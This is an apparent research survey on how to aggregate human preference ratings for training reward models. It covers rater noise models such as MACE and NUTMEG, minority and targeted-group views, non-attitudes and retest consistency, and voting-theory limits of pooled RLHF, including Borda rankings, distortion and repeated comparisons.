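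A full error table does not solve the problem. It would correctly record that minority raters reject 60% of the replies that the majority accepts and all of those that the majority rejects. The model therefore treats their approval as conclusive, since they never approve a bad reply, but gives their objections a weight of only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, because they object so often. In the example of the false reply, the chance that it is acceptable rises from 60% to 80%. The model treats people with a stricter standard as oversensitive, even when they object to something everyone would reject.

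MACE fits the same answers perfectly by assuming that the rater pays attention 40% of the time and otherwise clicks "unacceptable" without reading. A company that used this score to decide which raters to invite back would drop some of its most careful ones.

The data contain evidence against these models. If minority raters made independent errors on 30% of replies, three of them would all be wrong together on only 2.7%, but the models count all three as wrong together on 30%. A model that assumes independent errors cannot represent this pattern, and a builder can see it only if the same people have judged many of the same replies.

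*Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies the related problem of judges who estimate experts' competence from how often they expect to agree with them. It notes that the log-odds rule is optimal when the weights reflect the experts' true competence. If the judge is a consensus that excludes a minority, the weights measure conformity as well as competence.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) observes that several proposed replacements for majority voting still aimed to find the "correct" label. Assuming a single correct label is most limiting for subjective tasks, where agreement is often low, because a model built on that assumption can only treat disagreement as rater error. Belay and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for a well-known dataset of emotions and 0.46 for one of hate speech, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

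### One true label for each group

A model can allow for both carelessness and real differences by giving each group its own true labels. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) makes this change to MACE. A rater who pays attention gives the true label of their own group, and a rater who doesn't answers out of habit, as in MACE. A minority rater who agrees with the rest of the minority therefore counts as attentive.

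Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated raters, so they knew each rater's true opinions. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, and 500 items, each with two possible labels. Each item received five labels, so the average rater gave about 17. The two groups held opposite views on a share of the items, which the researchers varied from none to all. They also varied the rate of careless answers from 0% to 25%.

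MACE, Dawid-Skene, majority vote and two other standard methods recovered the majority's labels well, but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's as the share of divisive items rose. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated with the truth at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. These averages include simulations in which the groups disagreed about nearly everything, which are the hardest cases for MACE, so the gap would probably be smaller in a dataset with only a few divisive items.

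The researchers then fixed the share of divisive items at 20% and the rate of careless answers at 10%, and varied the size of the minority and the number of labels per item. NUTMEG recovered the minority's true label this often:

| Labels per item | Minority is 10% of raters | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% |

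These figures are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. The groups agree on 80% of items here, so a method that recovered the majority's labels perfectly and assigned them to the minority too would be right about the minority 80% of the time. With five labels per item, NUTMEG is 5 points more accurate than this baseline for a minority of 20%, but 8 points less accurate for a minority of 10%. For the smaller minority, presuming agreement would have given more accurate labels overall, although it would have been wrong on every item where the groups really differed.

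The main reason is that the minority's labels are scarce. With five raters chosen at random, about a third of items get no label from a minority of 20%, and nearly 60% get none from a minority of 10%. NUTMEG fills these gaps with guesses based on other items. Where an item has only one minority label, that label may be a careless one. Ivey and colleagues recommend having each group label enough items instead of just collecting more labels overall. A builder can also leave out the guesses, as the researchers did in their tests on real data.

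NUTMEG also overestimates disagreement between the groups when there is very little and underestimates it when there is a great deal, and both errors grow with the rate of careless answers. Ivey and colleagues attribute this to the larger effect that a few contrary answers have at the extremes. Simple arithmetic gives the same pattern. If the groups agree on every item, any mistake in the minority's labels looks like a disagreement. If they actually disagree on 20% of items, and 15% of the minority's estimated labels are wrong, spread evenly over all items, the groups will appear to disagree on 29%.

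NUTMEG's starting assumption pushes in the same direction. Before any data comes in, the model treats every label as equally likely for a group, whatever labels other groups give. With two options, this implies that any two groups will disagree on half of all items. The model is therefore built on the assumption that groups differ but people within each group agree. Partial pooling between the groups' labels would be an obvious improvement. When a minority group has only one label on an item, the model could then also use the majority's labels to estimate the minority's view, to the extent that the two groups usually agree.

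On real data the results were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known age, gender, race and education rated how polite or offensive a text was. They trained small language models on labels from each method and compared the models' predictions with the answers of a separate set of raters. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels did significantly better than models trained on MACE's labels, majority votes or every rater's separate labels when the researchers grouped people by age, gender or education, but not by race. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than any other. The researchers left out groups that supplied 5% of the labels or less, so this test doesn't measure how well the methods work for the smallest minorities.

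The offensiveness result illustrates a basic limitation of NUTMEG, which requires someone to assign every rater to a group before it runs. When Ivey and colleagues read the difficult examples, they found disagreements that did not follow their groupings. For instance, whether raters find a compliment containing a swear word offensive depends on how they feel about swearing. People who object to swearing may form a real group with a consistent view, but NUTMEG cannot find them if the builder has sorted everyone by age. A careful rater who disagrees with their own group gets a low score for attention, as the minority rater does in MACE. Ivey and colleagues say that builders could instead form groups by clustering raters' answers, but they did not test this.

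### Letting the people a text targets judge it

An earlier approach used group membership to choose whose judgment counts on a particular item. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, a study of offensive comments, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argued that members of the group a comment targets are usually well placed to say whether it is harmful, because it affects them and they have the most relevant experience. That group may be a small part of the rater pool, so a majority vote can hide its opinion.

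One part of their system predicted which group a comment targets. The other predicted the rating, from 0 to 4, that a particular person would give, based on the comment, the person's demographic traits and answers to a short survey about online content. Together, the two parts estimated how the targeted group would rate a comment, so that a moderator could look at comments on which that group and the majority differ.

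The system's average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 points, 22% lower than the 0.76 for a model given only the text. But on 100 comments that the researchers labeled by hand, it identified exactly the right targeted groups only 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

Knowing one thing about a rater hardly improved predictions of their ratings. Across all raters, predictions from the text alone were off by an average of 0.88 points. Adding the rater's race left the error at 0.88, and adding whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem reduced it only to 0.87. All the demographic traits together reduced it to 0.79, and adding the survey answers reduced it to 0.69. Attitudes evidently carried information that demographic traits did not, which fits the later finding that views on swearing cut across demographic groups.

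Fleisig and colleagues warned against attributing one opinion to all members of a group. Their system predicts each person's rating and estimates how much members of the targeted group disagree. They recommended using it to decide where to collect more judgments from a community, not to replace those judgments.

Dawid and Skene's method estimates from the data whose ratings to trust, but this approach relies on an argument that the targeted group's opinion matters most. A builder has to make that judgment because it can't be derived from the data. The argument is persuasive for insults, but it gives less guidance on blunt correction, which has no obvious target group.

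### When carelessness passes for a perspective

Preserving every disagreement causes the opposite failure, in which a model treats rater error as real disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues' system learned from every rating as a separate example and could not discount careless ones. Ivey and colleagues make this criticism of a whole class of methods that learn from individual labels. In their politeness test, even a simple majority vote often removed enough noise to work better than training on everyone's separate labels.

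Carelessness alone can produce a lot of apparent disagreement. Suppose three people with identical views label each item yes or no, and each independently slips 10% of the time. They will split two to one on 27% of items. A pipeline that treated every dissenting label as a real difference of opinion would record a minority view on each of those items, although nobody holds it.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) faces this problem with HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post. The study argues that majority voting presents value judgments as facts and makes models overconfident about contested posts. But it acknowledges that a two-to-one split might mean that one rater misread the post, and that three raters are too few to tell. It hypothesizes that its argument extends to reward models.

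Predictive accuracy is a poor safeguard against this mistake, because careless people can be very predictable. In the phrase game, the seven spammers nearly always answered "new", so a model with a separate output for each player would have predicted their answers almost perfectly. A builder who took that accuracy as proof of a distinct perspective would preserve careless answers as if they were real judgments.

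A builder can avoid both failures more easily by measuring carelessness without relying on agreement about the disputed questions. One way is to mix in control questions with known and varied answers, which MACE can already use. In the example of blunt replies, a builder could estimate each rater's accuracy using only control questions about plain facts. The minority raters would then score 100% and keep their full weight, while someone who always clicked the same option would fail. But a rater who passes every control question may still have misread "bluntly", or may have no settled view about bluntness.

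## Whether differing answers express differing views

Every estimate in the running example is based on the assumption that the rater has a view about blunt correction and that the rating reflects it, if noisily. The strongest case against reading disagreement as a difference in values starts by rejecting this assumption. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the answers developers collect for RLHF express no preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers. They draw on sixty years of work in psychology and political science, which describes three ways people can answer a question without revealing the value it is meant to measure.

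### No view, a new view or another question

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were barely correlated on several issues. Many of them seemed to have no opinion. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically. A rater who has never thought about blunt correction still has to choose a position on the slider. A non-attitude can be recognized because it changes at random when the question is repeated and has no connection with the person's answers to related questions.

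People also often have no ranking of the options until someone asks for one, and then they work it out from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this "the construction of preference" in 1995. People may choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or judge a treatment differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. A rater who has just read a rude reply may think of manners when judging a blunt correction, while one who has just read a dangerous error may think of accuracy. Constructed preferences change with the wording, order or type of question, but they can look stable if these stay the same. They still carry some information, because they show which considerations matter to the person.

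The third possibility is that people understand the same question differently. In psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits, a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. These raters can have clear preferences and disagree only about what the word means.

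Someone who misreads a question the same way each time will pass a retest, because a retest compares their answers only with each other. Suppose a person's true position is 75, but reading "bluntly" as "rudely" lowers each of their ratings by 35 points. However often they are asked, each rating will be 40 plus noise, so the difference between any two ratings reflects only the noise and not the misreading.

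In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, no rating moved by more than one point. But agreement between raters on whether two answers had similar meanings was only 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Each rater may have had a consistent idea of what counts as the same meaning that the others didn't share.

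| What lies behind the answer | Same question later | Same question in other words |
|---|---|---|
| No view | Changes at random | Changes at random |
| A view formed on the spot | Often stays the same | Often changes |
| A different reading of the question | Stays the same | Changes if the new words remove the ambiguity |
| A settled view | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Researchers look for misreadings by testing for differential item functioning. They compare people from different groups who answered the other questions alike, and check whether their answers to one question still differ by group. If they do, the groups may be reading that question differently. But the same difference would appear if one group shared the others' views on everything except blunt correction, so researchers still have to ask people what they took the question to mean.

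### What happens when people answer again

Few preference datasets repeat their questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small exception, in which people compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten people came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that gap could be due to chance.

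Two different populations would produce a rate of 68%. In one, 36% of choices rest on a settled preference and the rest are coin flips, half of which match by luck (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). In the other, everyone has a mild preference and picks the favored answer four times out of five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). This arithmetic ignores ties, which the retest allowed, but even with ties, one repetition cannot distinguish people with no preference from people with a weak one.

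Studies with more repetitions suggest that most people do tend toward one answer on a moral question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. When nearly everyone agreed about a case, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial cases, they gave a different answer 10% to 18% of the time. Answers to one case split 53% to 47%, yet the average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time. If everyone had been flipping a coin, that figure would have been about 60%, so most of the split came from people who leaned steadily toward different patients.

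Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people, who departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Instability may be higher in the wider population, because only these 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed at least three sessions. In the chatbot retest, people gave the same answer 68% of the time. If every choice there rested on a mild preference, that would correspond to departing from their usual answer 20% of the time, at the top of this range.

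*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides evidence for constructed preferences. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these trials. One had picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

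This shows that raters' explanations can be unreliable, but not that the raters would have chosen differently a second time. They saw the swapped answer without the other one next to it, so they had to rely on memory, and people can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one again. About 40% of the raters showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations matched the answer the rater had originally chosen.

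### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problems in existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points even though the same person was rating the same reply from the same chatbot to the same message. One person, for example, rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the pairs as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

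These cases are weak evidence about people's values. The researchers classified the pairs partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. Of the 44 pairs, 26 involved pleasantries or factual questions and only four involved moral or political ones. The pairs also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. For near-identical prompts in PRISM generally, the paper gives two rates of inconsistency, 19.9% and 54.9%, and does not explain the difference.

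In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Each person rated each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. Across three such pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings across all raters were 80 and 65, respectively. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since a reader could see a worse intention in "ignoring alarms" than in raising power, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

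The paper's best-known result concerns the effect of removing inconsistent raters. According to the paper's abstract, this flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale, but the appendix supports a smaller effect.

To measure inconsistency, the researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated

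inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores

A value well below 1 means that the rater scored prompts within a theme more alike than prompts in general. The researchers then split the raters at the median. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

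To reach verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The abstract's figure probably comes from adding these, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The researchers report no comparison with halves chosen at random, which would also reverse some close verdicts.

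A more basic problem is that this measure does not use repeated answers. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to harmful, so a careful rater should score prompts on one theme differently. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity, and one rater gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 while another gives all five 100. The second rater will usually score as more consistent, although the first may have read the prompts more closely. The second rater's average is also higher, and this pattern could account for some of the strong correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as evidence that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

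Their statistical model also suggests that the measure depends more on the question than on the person. After allowing for known traits, differences between raters account for about 11% of the remaining variation in inconsistency, and differences between themes account for about 51%. This supports examining the themes more than it supports removing people.

### Why this undermines both presumptions

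The conceptual objection stands even if the numbers are weaker than the abstract suggests. Anyone who presumes either agreement or difference assumes that every rater has a position. If someone with no view about blunt correction rates it 40, a builder who settles on either 70 or 40 invents a view for them.

When a rater chooses between two answers, Ghafouri and colleagues write the rater's true preference as 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means the rater has no preference. The partial-pooling formula cannot represent ∅. MACE comes closer because it allows for answers that carry no information, but it attributes them to carelessness, even though a conscientious rater may have no opinion.

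Raters with no view also distort estimates of what the other raters prefer. Suppose 30% of raters pick at random between a short answer and a long one, and 20% of the others prefer the short one. The short answer will get 29% of choices (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%), which overstates its support among raters with a view by almost half.

Agreement can be just as misleading as disagreement. If a shared wording brings the same consideration to every rater's mind, their answers will cluster even though another wording would have shifted them all. Raters can also prefer the same reply as more "helpful" while meaning different things by the word. If some mean informative and others mean warm, they would disagree about a reply that was informative but cold. A pipeline that investigates only disagreement would miss both problems.

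### What raters say about their disagreements

Asking raters why they disagreed gives more direct evidence than inferring the reason from their scores. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three experts read English Reddit comments and answer questions about each comment's main toxic implication, such as whom it targets. The experts then reviewed their disagreements on 47 comments, and could see one another's answers. Before the review, all three had given the same answer on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question.

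One comment said that Turkey's president had abandoned secularism and asked whether an earthquake was God's punishment. One expert thought the implication concerned harm to Muslim Turks, another the president's behavior, and the third his government's behavior. After discussion, they accepted all three descriptions as correct. Most of the remaining disagreements involved interpretations that each expert considered valid.

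The review probably understates real disagreement. Schouten and colleagues included only comments that the experts already agreed had a toxic implication, which left out disputes about whether a comment was toxic at all. The experts may also have conceded more easily after seeing that the others had answered differently. Even so, the result shows that a pipeline can record a conflict between people who find, when they talk it over, that they were describing different parts of the same thing.

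*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that differences between raters are not just noise. Four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgment. The researchers removed much of the influence of the sentences themselves, then trained a classifier to recognize who had written an answer. It was right 57% of the time from a single answer, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 answers by the same person.

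Random answers would not leave such a recognizable pattern. But the classifier could also use habits that have nothing to do with values. One of the four raters wrote longer explanations, and another used more words like "might" and chose "neutral" most often. A rater who always read "follows from" unusually strictly would also be easy to recognize. The study therefore counts against non-attitudes as the main explanation for these raters' differences, but not against misreading.

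Li and colleagues provide evidence about harm, which is closer to values. They found that people's education, their experience of toxic content and the prompt's topic helped explain differences in their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same kinds of personal traits barely predicted inconsistency in the same dataset. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the direction of people's ratings and the second concerns how much those ratings scatter. If the ratings had been mostly non-attitudes, nothing about the raters should have predicted the direction of their ratings. However, the traits could have affected the ratings partly by changing how people read the prompts.

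### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers that carry no signal, and repairing questions that people misread. The easiest part to automate is a filter that repeats some questions and drops raters who contradict themselves, but it can remove people who hold real views.

Suppose that one community considers bluntness fine between friends but insulting to a stranger. When a question doesn't say who is being corrected, the community's members may picture a friend one day and a stranger the next, so the missing detail makes their answers vary even though their values stay the same. They give their usual answer 75% of the time, while other raters give theirs 90% of the time. The pipeline's builder repeats 15 two-way choices and keeps only raters who match their earlier answers on at least 11. About 88% of the other raters pass, but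 only 28% of the community's members do. If the community made up a fifth of the raters before the filter, it makes up about 7% afterwards.

Downweighting has a weaker effect in the same direction, because it pulls the estimates of less consistent raters further toward the majority's view. A rater whose six answers averaged 40, with the usual noise of 25 points, received an estimate of 55 under partial pooling. If inconsistency raises that rater's noise to 40 points, the weight on their own answers falls from 0.49 to 0.27 and their estimate rises to 62.

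Selecting for consistency could favor people who apply one simple rule over people who consider the whole case. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable on harder cases, among people who weighed more factors and among those who took longer to decide. Filtering can also remove much of the data. After the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called an answer "much better", which left 291 of 821 judgments.

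Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that signal is a matter of degree, so developers should grade answers instead of sorting them into valid and invalid. They regard preferring one answer in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. By that standard, the community members in the example should have stayed in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

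Repairing the question avoids penalizing people for its faults, but a builder can take the repair too far. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recounts how UCLA researchers, seeking agreement, defined television violence so tightly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed on a result that few viewers would have accepted. In the example of blunt correction, asking separately about friends and strangers would remove the ambiguity without telling anyone what to think of bluntness.

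A changed answer can also be an improvement. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues studied relied on fewer factors in later sessions. They may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. The researchers could not tell which had happened for a given person, even from several sessions of choices, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

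## How much data it takes to tell difference from noise

Suppose an assistant can correct a user bluntly (answer A) or gently (answer B). Seventy percent of people prefer A by 1 unit on the reward scale of the Bradley-Terry formula. The other 30% find bluntness insulting and prefer B by 3 units. A's average lead is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

so B gives people more utility on average. But if each person compares the two answers once, A wins more often. Under the formula, someone who prefers A by 1 picks it 73.1% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 3 still picks A 4.7% of the time. A's share of the votes is therefore

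0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

A population in which everyone preferred A by 0.104 would produce the same share. A developer with one anonymous comparison from each of a million people could not tell the two populations apart, and a standard reward model would give A a lead of 0.104 in both. No amount of such data could show that a presumption of agreement is wrong.

The reversal comes from the S-shaped curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability. A preference of 3 counts three times as much as a preference of 1 in the average utility, but it moves the probability only about twice as far from 50% (45 points instead of 23), because a probability can't exceed 100%. Counting votes averages people's preferences after the curve has compressed the strong ones. Averaging first and then applying the curve to −0.2 would give A a probability of only 45%.

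The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so weak preferences don't cause this problem. If the two groups preferred their answers by 0.1 and 0.3, A would win 49.5% of comparisons and the vote would correctly favor B.

### What pooled training ranks answers by

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a standard reward model learns from a mixed population. They assumed unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. Under these assumptions, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory equal to an answer's average chance of beating the available answers. With only two answers, the one that wins the vote has the higher Borda count, so the model ranks A above B in the example.

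The Borda ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same, reasonably shaped distribution for each answer. This fails when one answer divides people more than the others do. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it, but training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The researchers also proved that no deterministic method can recover the average-utility ranking from anonymous comparisons in every population.

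With three or more answers, a compromise that few people really want can rank first. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But medium wins 50.3% of comparisons against either, so it has the highest Borda count.

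The ranking can also depend on which answers the developer chooses to compare. Shirali and colleagues tested this with 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using the responses to estimate how much different groups favored each option. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. These results were calculated from survey answers rather than observed comparisons, but they suggest that the problem can also arise in real populations.

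Anonymous data can still show that something is missing from a reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average, using some comparisons about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. The average scores accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without labels. A low figure is a reason to investigate, but it can't show that people differ, because the method treats one person's momentary noise as part of the same hidden variation.

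### How much average utility is at stake

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much this ambiguity can reduce average utility. They measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst possible population. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β sets how reliably people choose the better option. If β is 5, someone who gets utility 1 from one option and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

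Their proof uses a population in which every vote is tied. Suppose β is 5 and 1% of people get utility 1 from one special option and nothing from the rest. The other 99% get about 0.004 from every option except the special one, which gives them nothing. Each option then wins half its comparisons against every other, even though the special option has about 2.5 times the average utility of the rest. With one comparison per person, no method can identify it, and when there are many options a random guess will almost always miss. The smallest distortion that any method can guarantee is therefore

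(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.5 for β = 5 and grows roughly in proportion to β.

If each person makes several different comparisons, a clever method could use the patterns in their answers to find the special option. But the same limit applies to any method that rarely picks an option that loses the vote against every other, as B does in the 70/30 population. RLHF and most respectable voting rules rarely pick such an option.

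RLHF does worse than this limit. When it also has to stay close to the starting model, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, and it does as well as any method can.

These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of people who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations, then trained a reward model on their anonymous choices. The model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A method that used answers from all three types raised this to 93.9%.

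### One choice among three

Asking each person to choose among three options can reveal differences that choices between two don't, even if each person answers only once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, start from a population split evenly between two types with exactly opposite preferences. The population's choices between any two options therefore split 50–50, as they would if nobody had a preference.

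Suppose half of people like length and half dislike it. Each step, from short to medium and from medium to long, raises an answer's value by 2 units for the first group and lowers it by 2 for the second. If people choose the best of three answers, one of each length, the long and short answers each get 44% of the votes and the medium one gets 12%. If people were indifferent to length, each answer would get a third.

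A single set of votes like this could also arise if everyone dislikes medium answers. Chidambaram and colleagues rule that out by assuming that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as length, so nobody can like both extremes more than the middle. They then use a result from earlier work in economics. With enough people, one choice each among three or more options is enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population. The result also requires the features to vary widely and the choice of questions to be unrelated to people's types.

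The practical gain was modest in their test with simulated personalities, two of which were exact opposites. A method that looked for hidden types predicted the choices of the opposed personalities with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy from pairwise choices, and 58.4% for both from three-way choices. Models trained on the true types reached about 76% and 77%. Identifiable types can in principle be recovered with enough data, but these figures suggest that doing so can take a lot of it.

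### Two answers from the same person

The most direct way to separate difference from noise is to ask people the same question again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two different people disagree with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. If the two answers are independent apart from the person's lasting tendency,

disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 × the variance in people's chances of picking A

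In the 70/30 population, two different people disagree 49.9% of the time, but a person contradicts their own earlier answer only 30.2% of the time. If everyone preferred A by 0.104, both rates would be 49.9%. Asking about fifty people the same question twice would usually be enough to tell these populations apart, but asking each person only once would not, no matter how many people answered.

As with the chatbot retest, repeats cannot distinguish people who have no view from people who find the two answers close. Saravanan and colleagues therefore recommend also letting people abstain. In their simulations, only data with both repeats and abstentions reliably distinguished between noise, lasting differences and missing preferences. They caution that a lasting difference can arise because someone consistently misreads the task.

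Shirali and colleagues similarly concluded that no M-estimator can use anonymous comparisons to consistently estimate how much people's rewards differ, meaning that its estimate need not approach the truth as data accumulate. M-estimators, which choose the value that minimizes a total loss over the data points, include maximum likelihood and most methods that developers use.

In a population used in one proof, option A wins two thirds of comparisons. Everyone might prefer A by 0.69 in log-odds. Or half of people might pick A 97% of the time and the other half 37%, which would make the average preference for A 1.41, about twice as strong.

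Their remedy needs only pairs of answers known to come from the same person. A model learns from these pairs how one person's answers go together, which gives an estimate of the variance. Training then uses that estimate to correct for the curve. The correction helped in their simulations, but it can fail when preferences are lopsided. In the 70/30 population, the correction would raise A's estimated lead from 0.10 to 0.17, although B is ahead by 0.20. The variance measures how far apart people are, but it doesn't show that the smaller group has the stronger preference.

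### How many repeats a ranking needs

The correction gives 0.17 because another population really does fit the same data. The table compares three populations, assuming that repeated answers are independent:

| Population | Average preference | A wins one comparison | Same answer twice | A in exactly two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.10 | A by 0.10 | 52.6% | 50.1% | 39.3% |
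| 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 3 | B by 0.20 | 52.6% | 69.8% | 30.4% |
| Half prefer A by 1.65, half prefer B by 1.31 | A by 0.17 | 52.6% | 69.8% | 22.3% |

Two answers per person show that people differ, but not which answer is better on average. A third answer distinguishes the last two populations, and a hundred or so people would usually be enough. But three answers can't distinguish some other pairs of populations, and the same is true of any fixed number of answers per person.

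*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives an exact rate for the number of repeated comparisons needed to rank AI models by average utility when preferences can vary in any way across people and tasks. To rank the models correctly, a developer must be able to collect a number of repeats per person and task that grows in proportion to log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. No method can improve on this rate, and several achieve it. Reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 adds about as many repeats as reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001.

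The obvious method needs far more repeats. It estimates each person's strength of preference from their own answers, limits the estimate to the possible range, and averages over people. Someone whose true preference is at the top of the range can be underestimated but never overestimated, so averaging over more people doesn't remove the error. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats, so the number needed grows as 1/gap², and a gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many.

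The better methods use a different way to express the strength of a preference. If p is a person's chance of picking A, their preference is

log(p / (1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

Here pᵏ is the chance that the person picks A k times in a row, which a developer can estimate from the person's answers without knowing p. With d comparisons, of which A won W, one of Aiyer and Shao's methods gives the person a score of

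(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

and averages the scores over people. On average, this equals the first d terms of the series, and the missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows.

With one comparison per person, the method is an ordinary vote. In the 70/30 population, it would favor A with up to seven comparisons per person and B with eight or more. At eight, the average score is only about −0.01, so it would take more than 100,000 people for the score to be even two standard errors from zero. With twenty comparisons per person, fewer than a thousand people would be enough. Extra answers from the same people can therefore help much more than answers from new people.

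Most people don't have to answer that often. Another of the methods, named after Russian roulette, draws a random number of comparisons for each person and gives extra weight to the later ones to make up for the people who stopped early. The average number per person stays constant as the gap shrinks, although a few people still have to answer many times. In simulations with five models and gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the average was between 1 and 2.24. The number of people needed still grows roughly as 1/gap².

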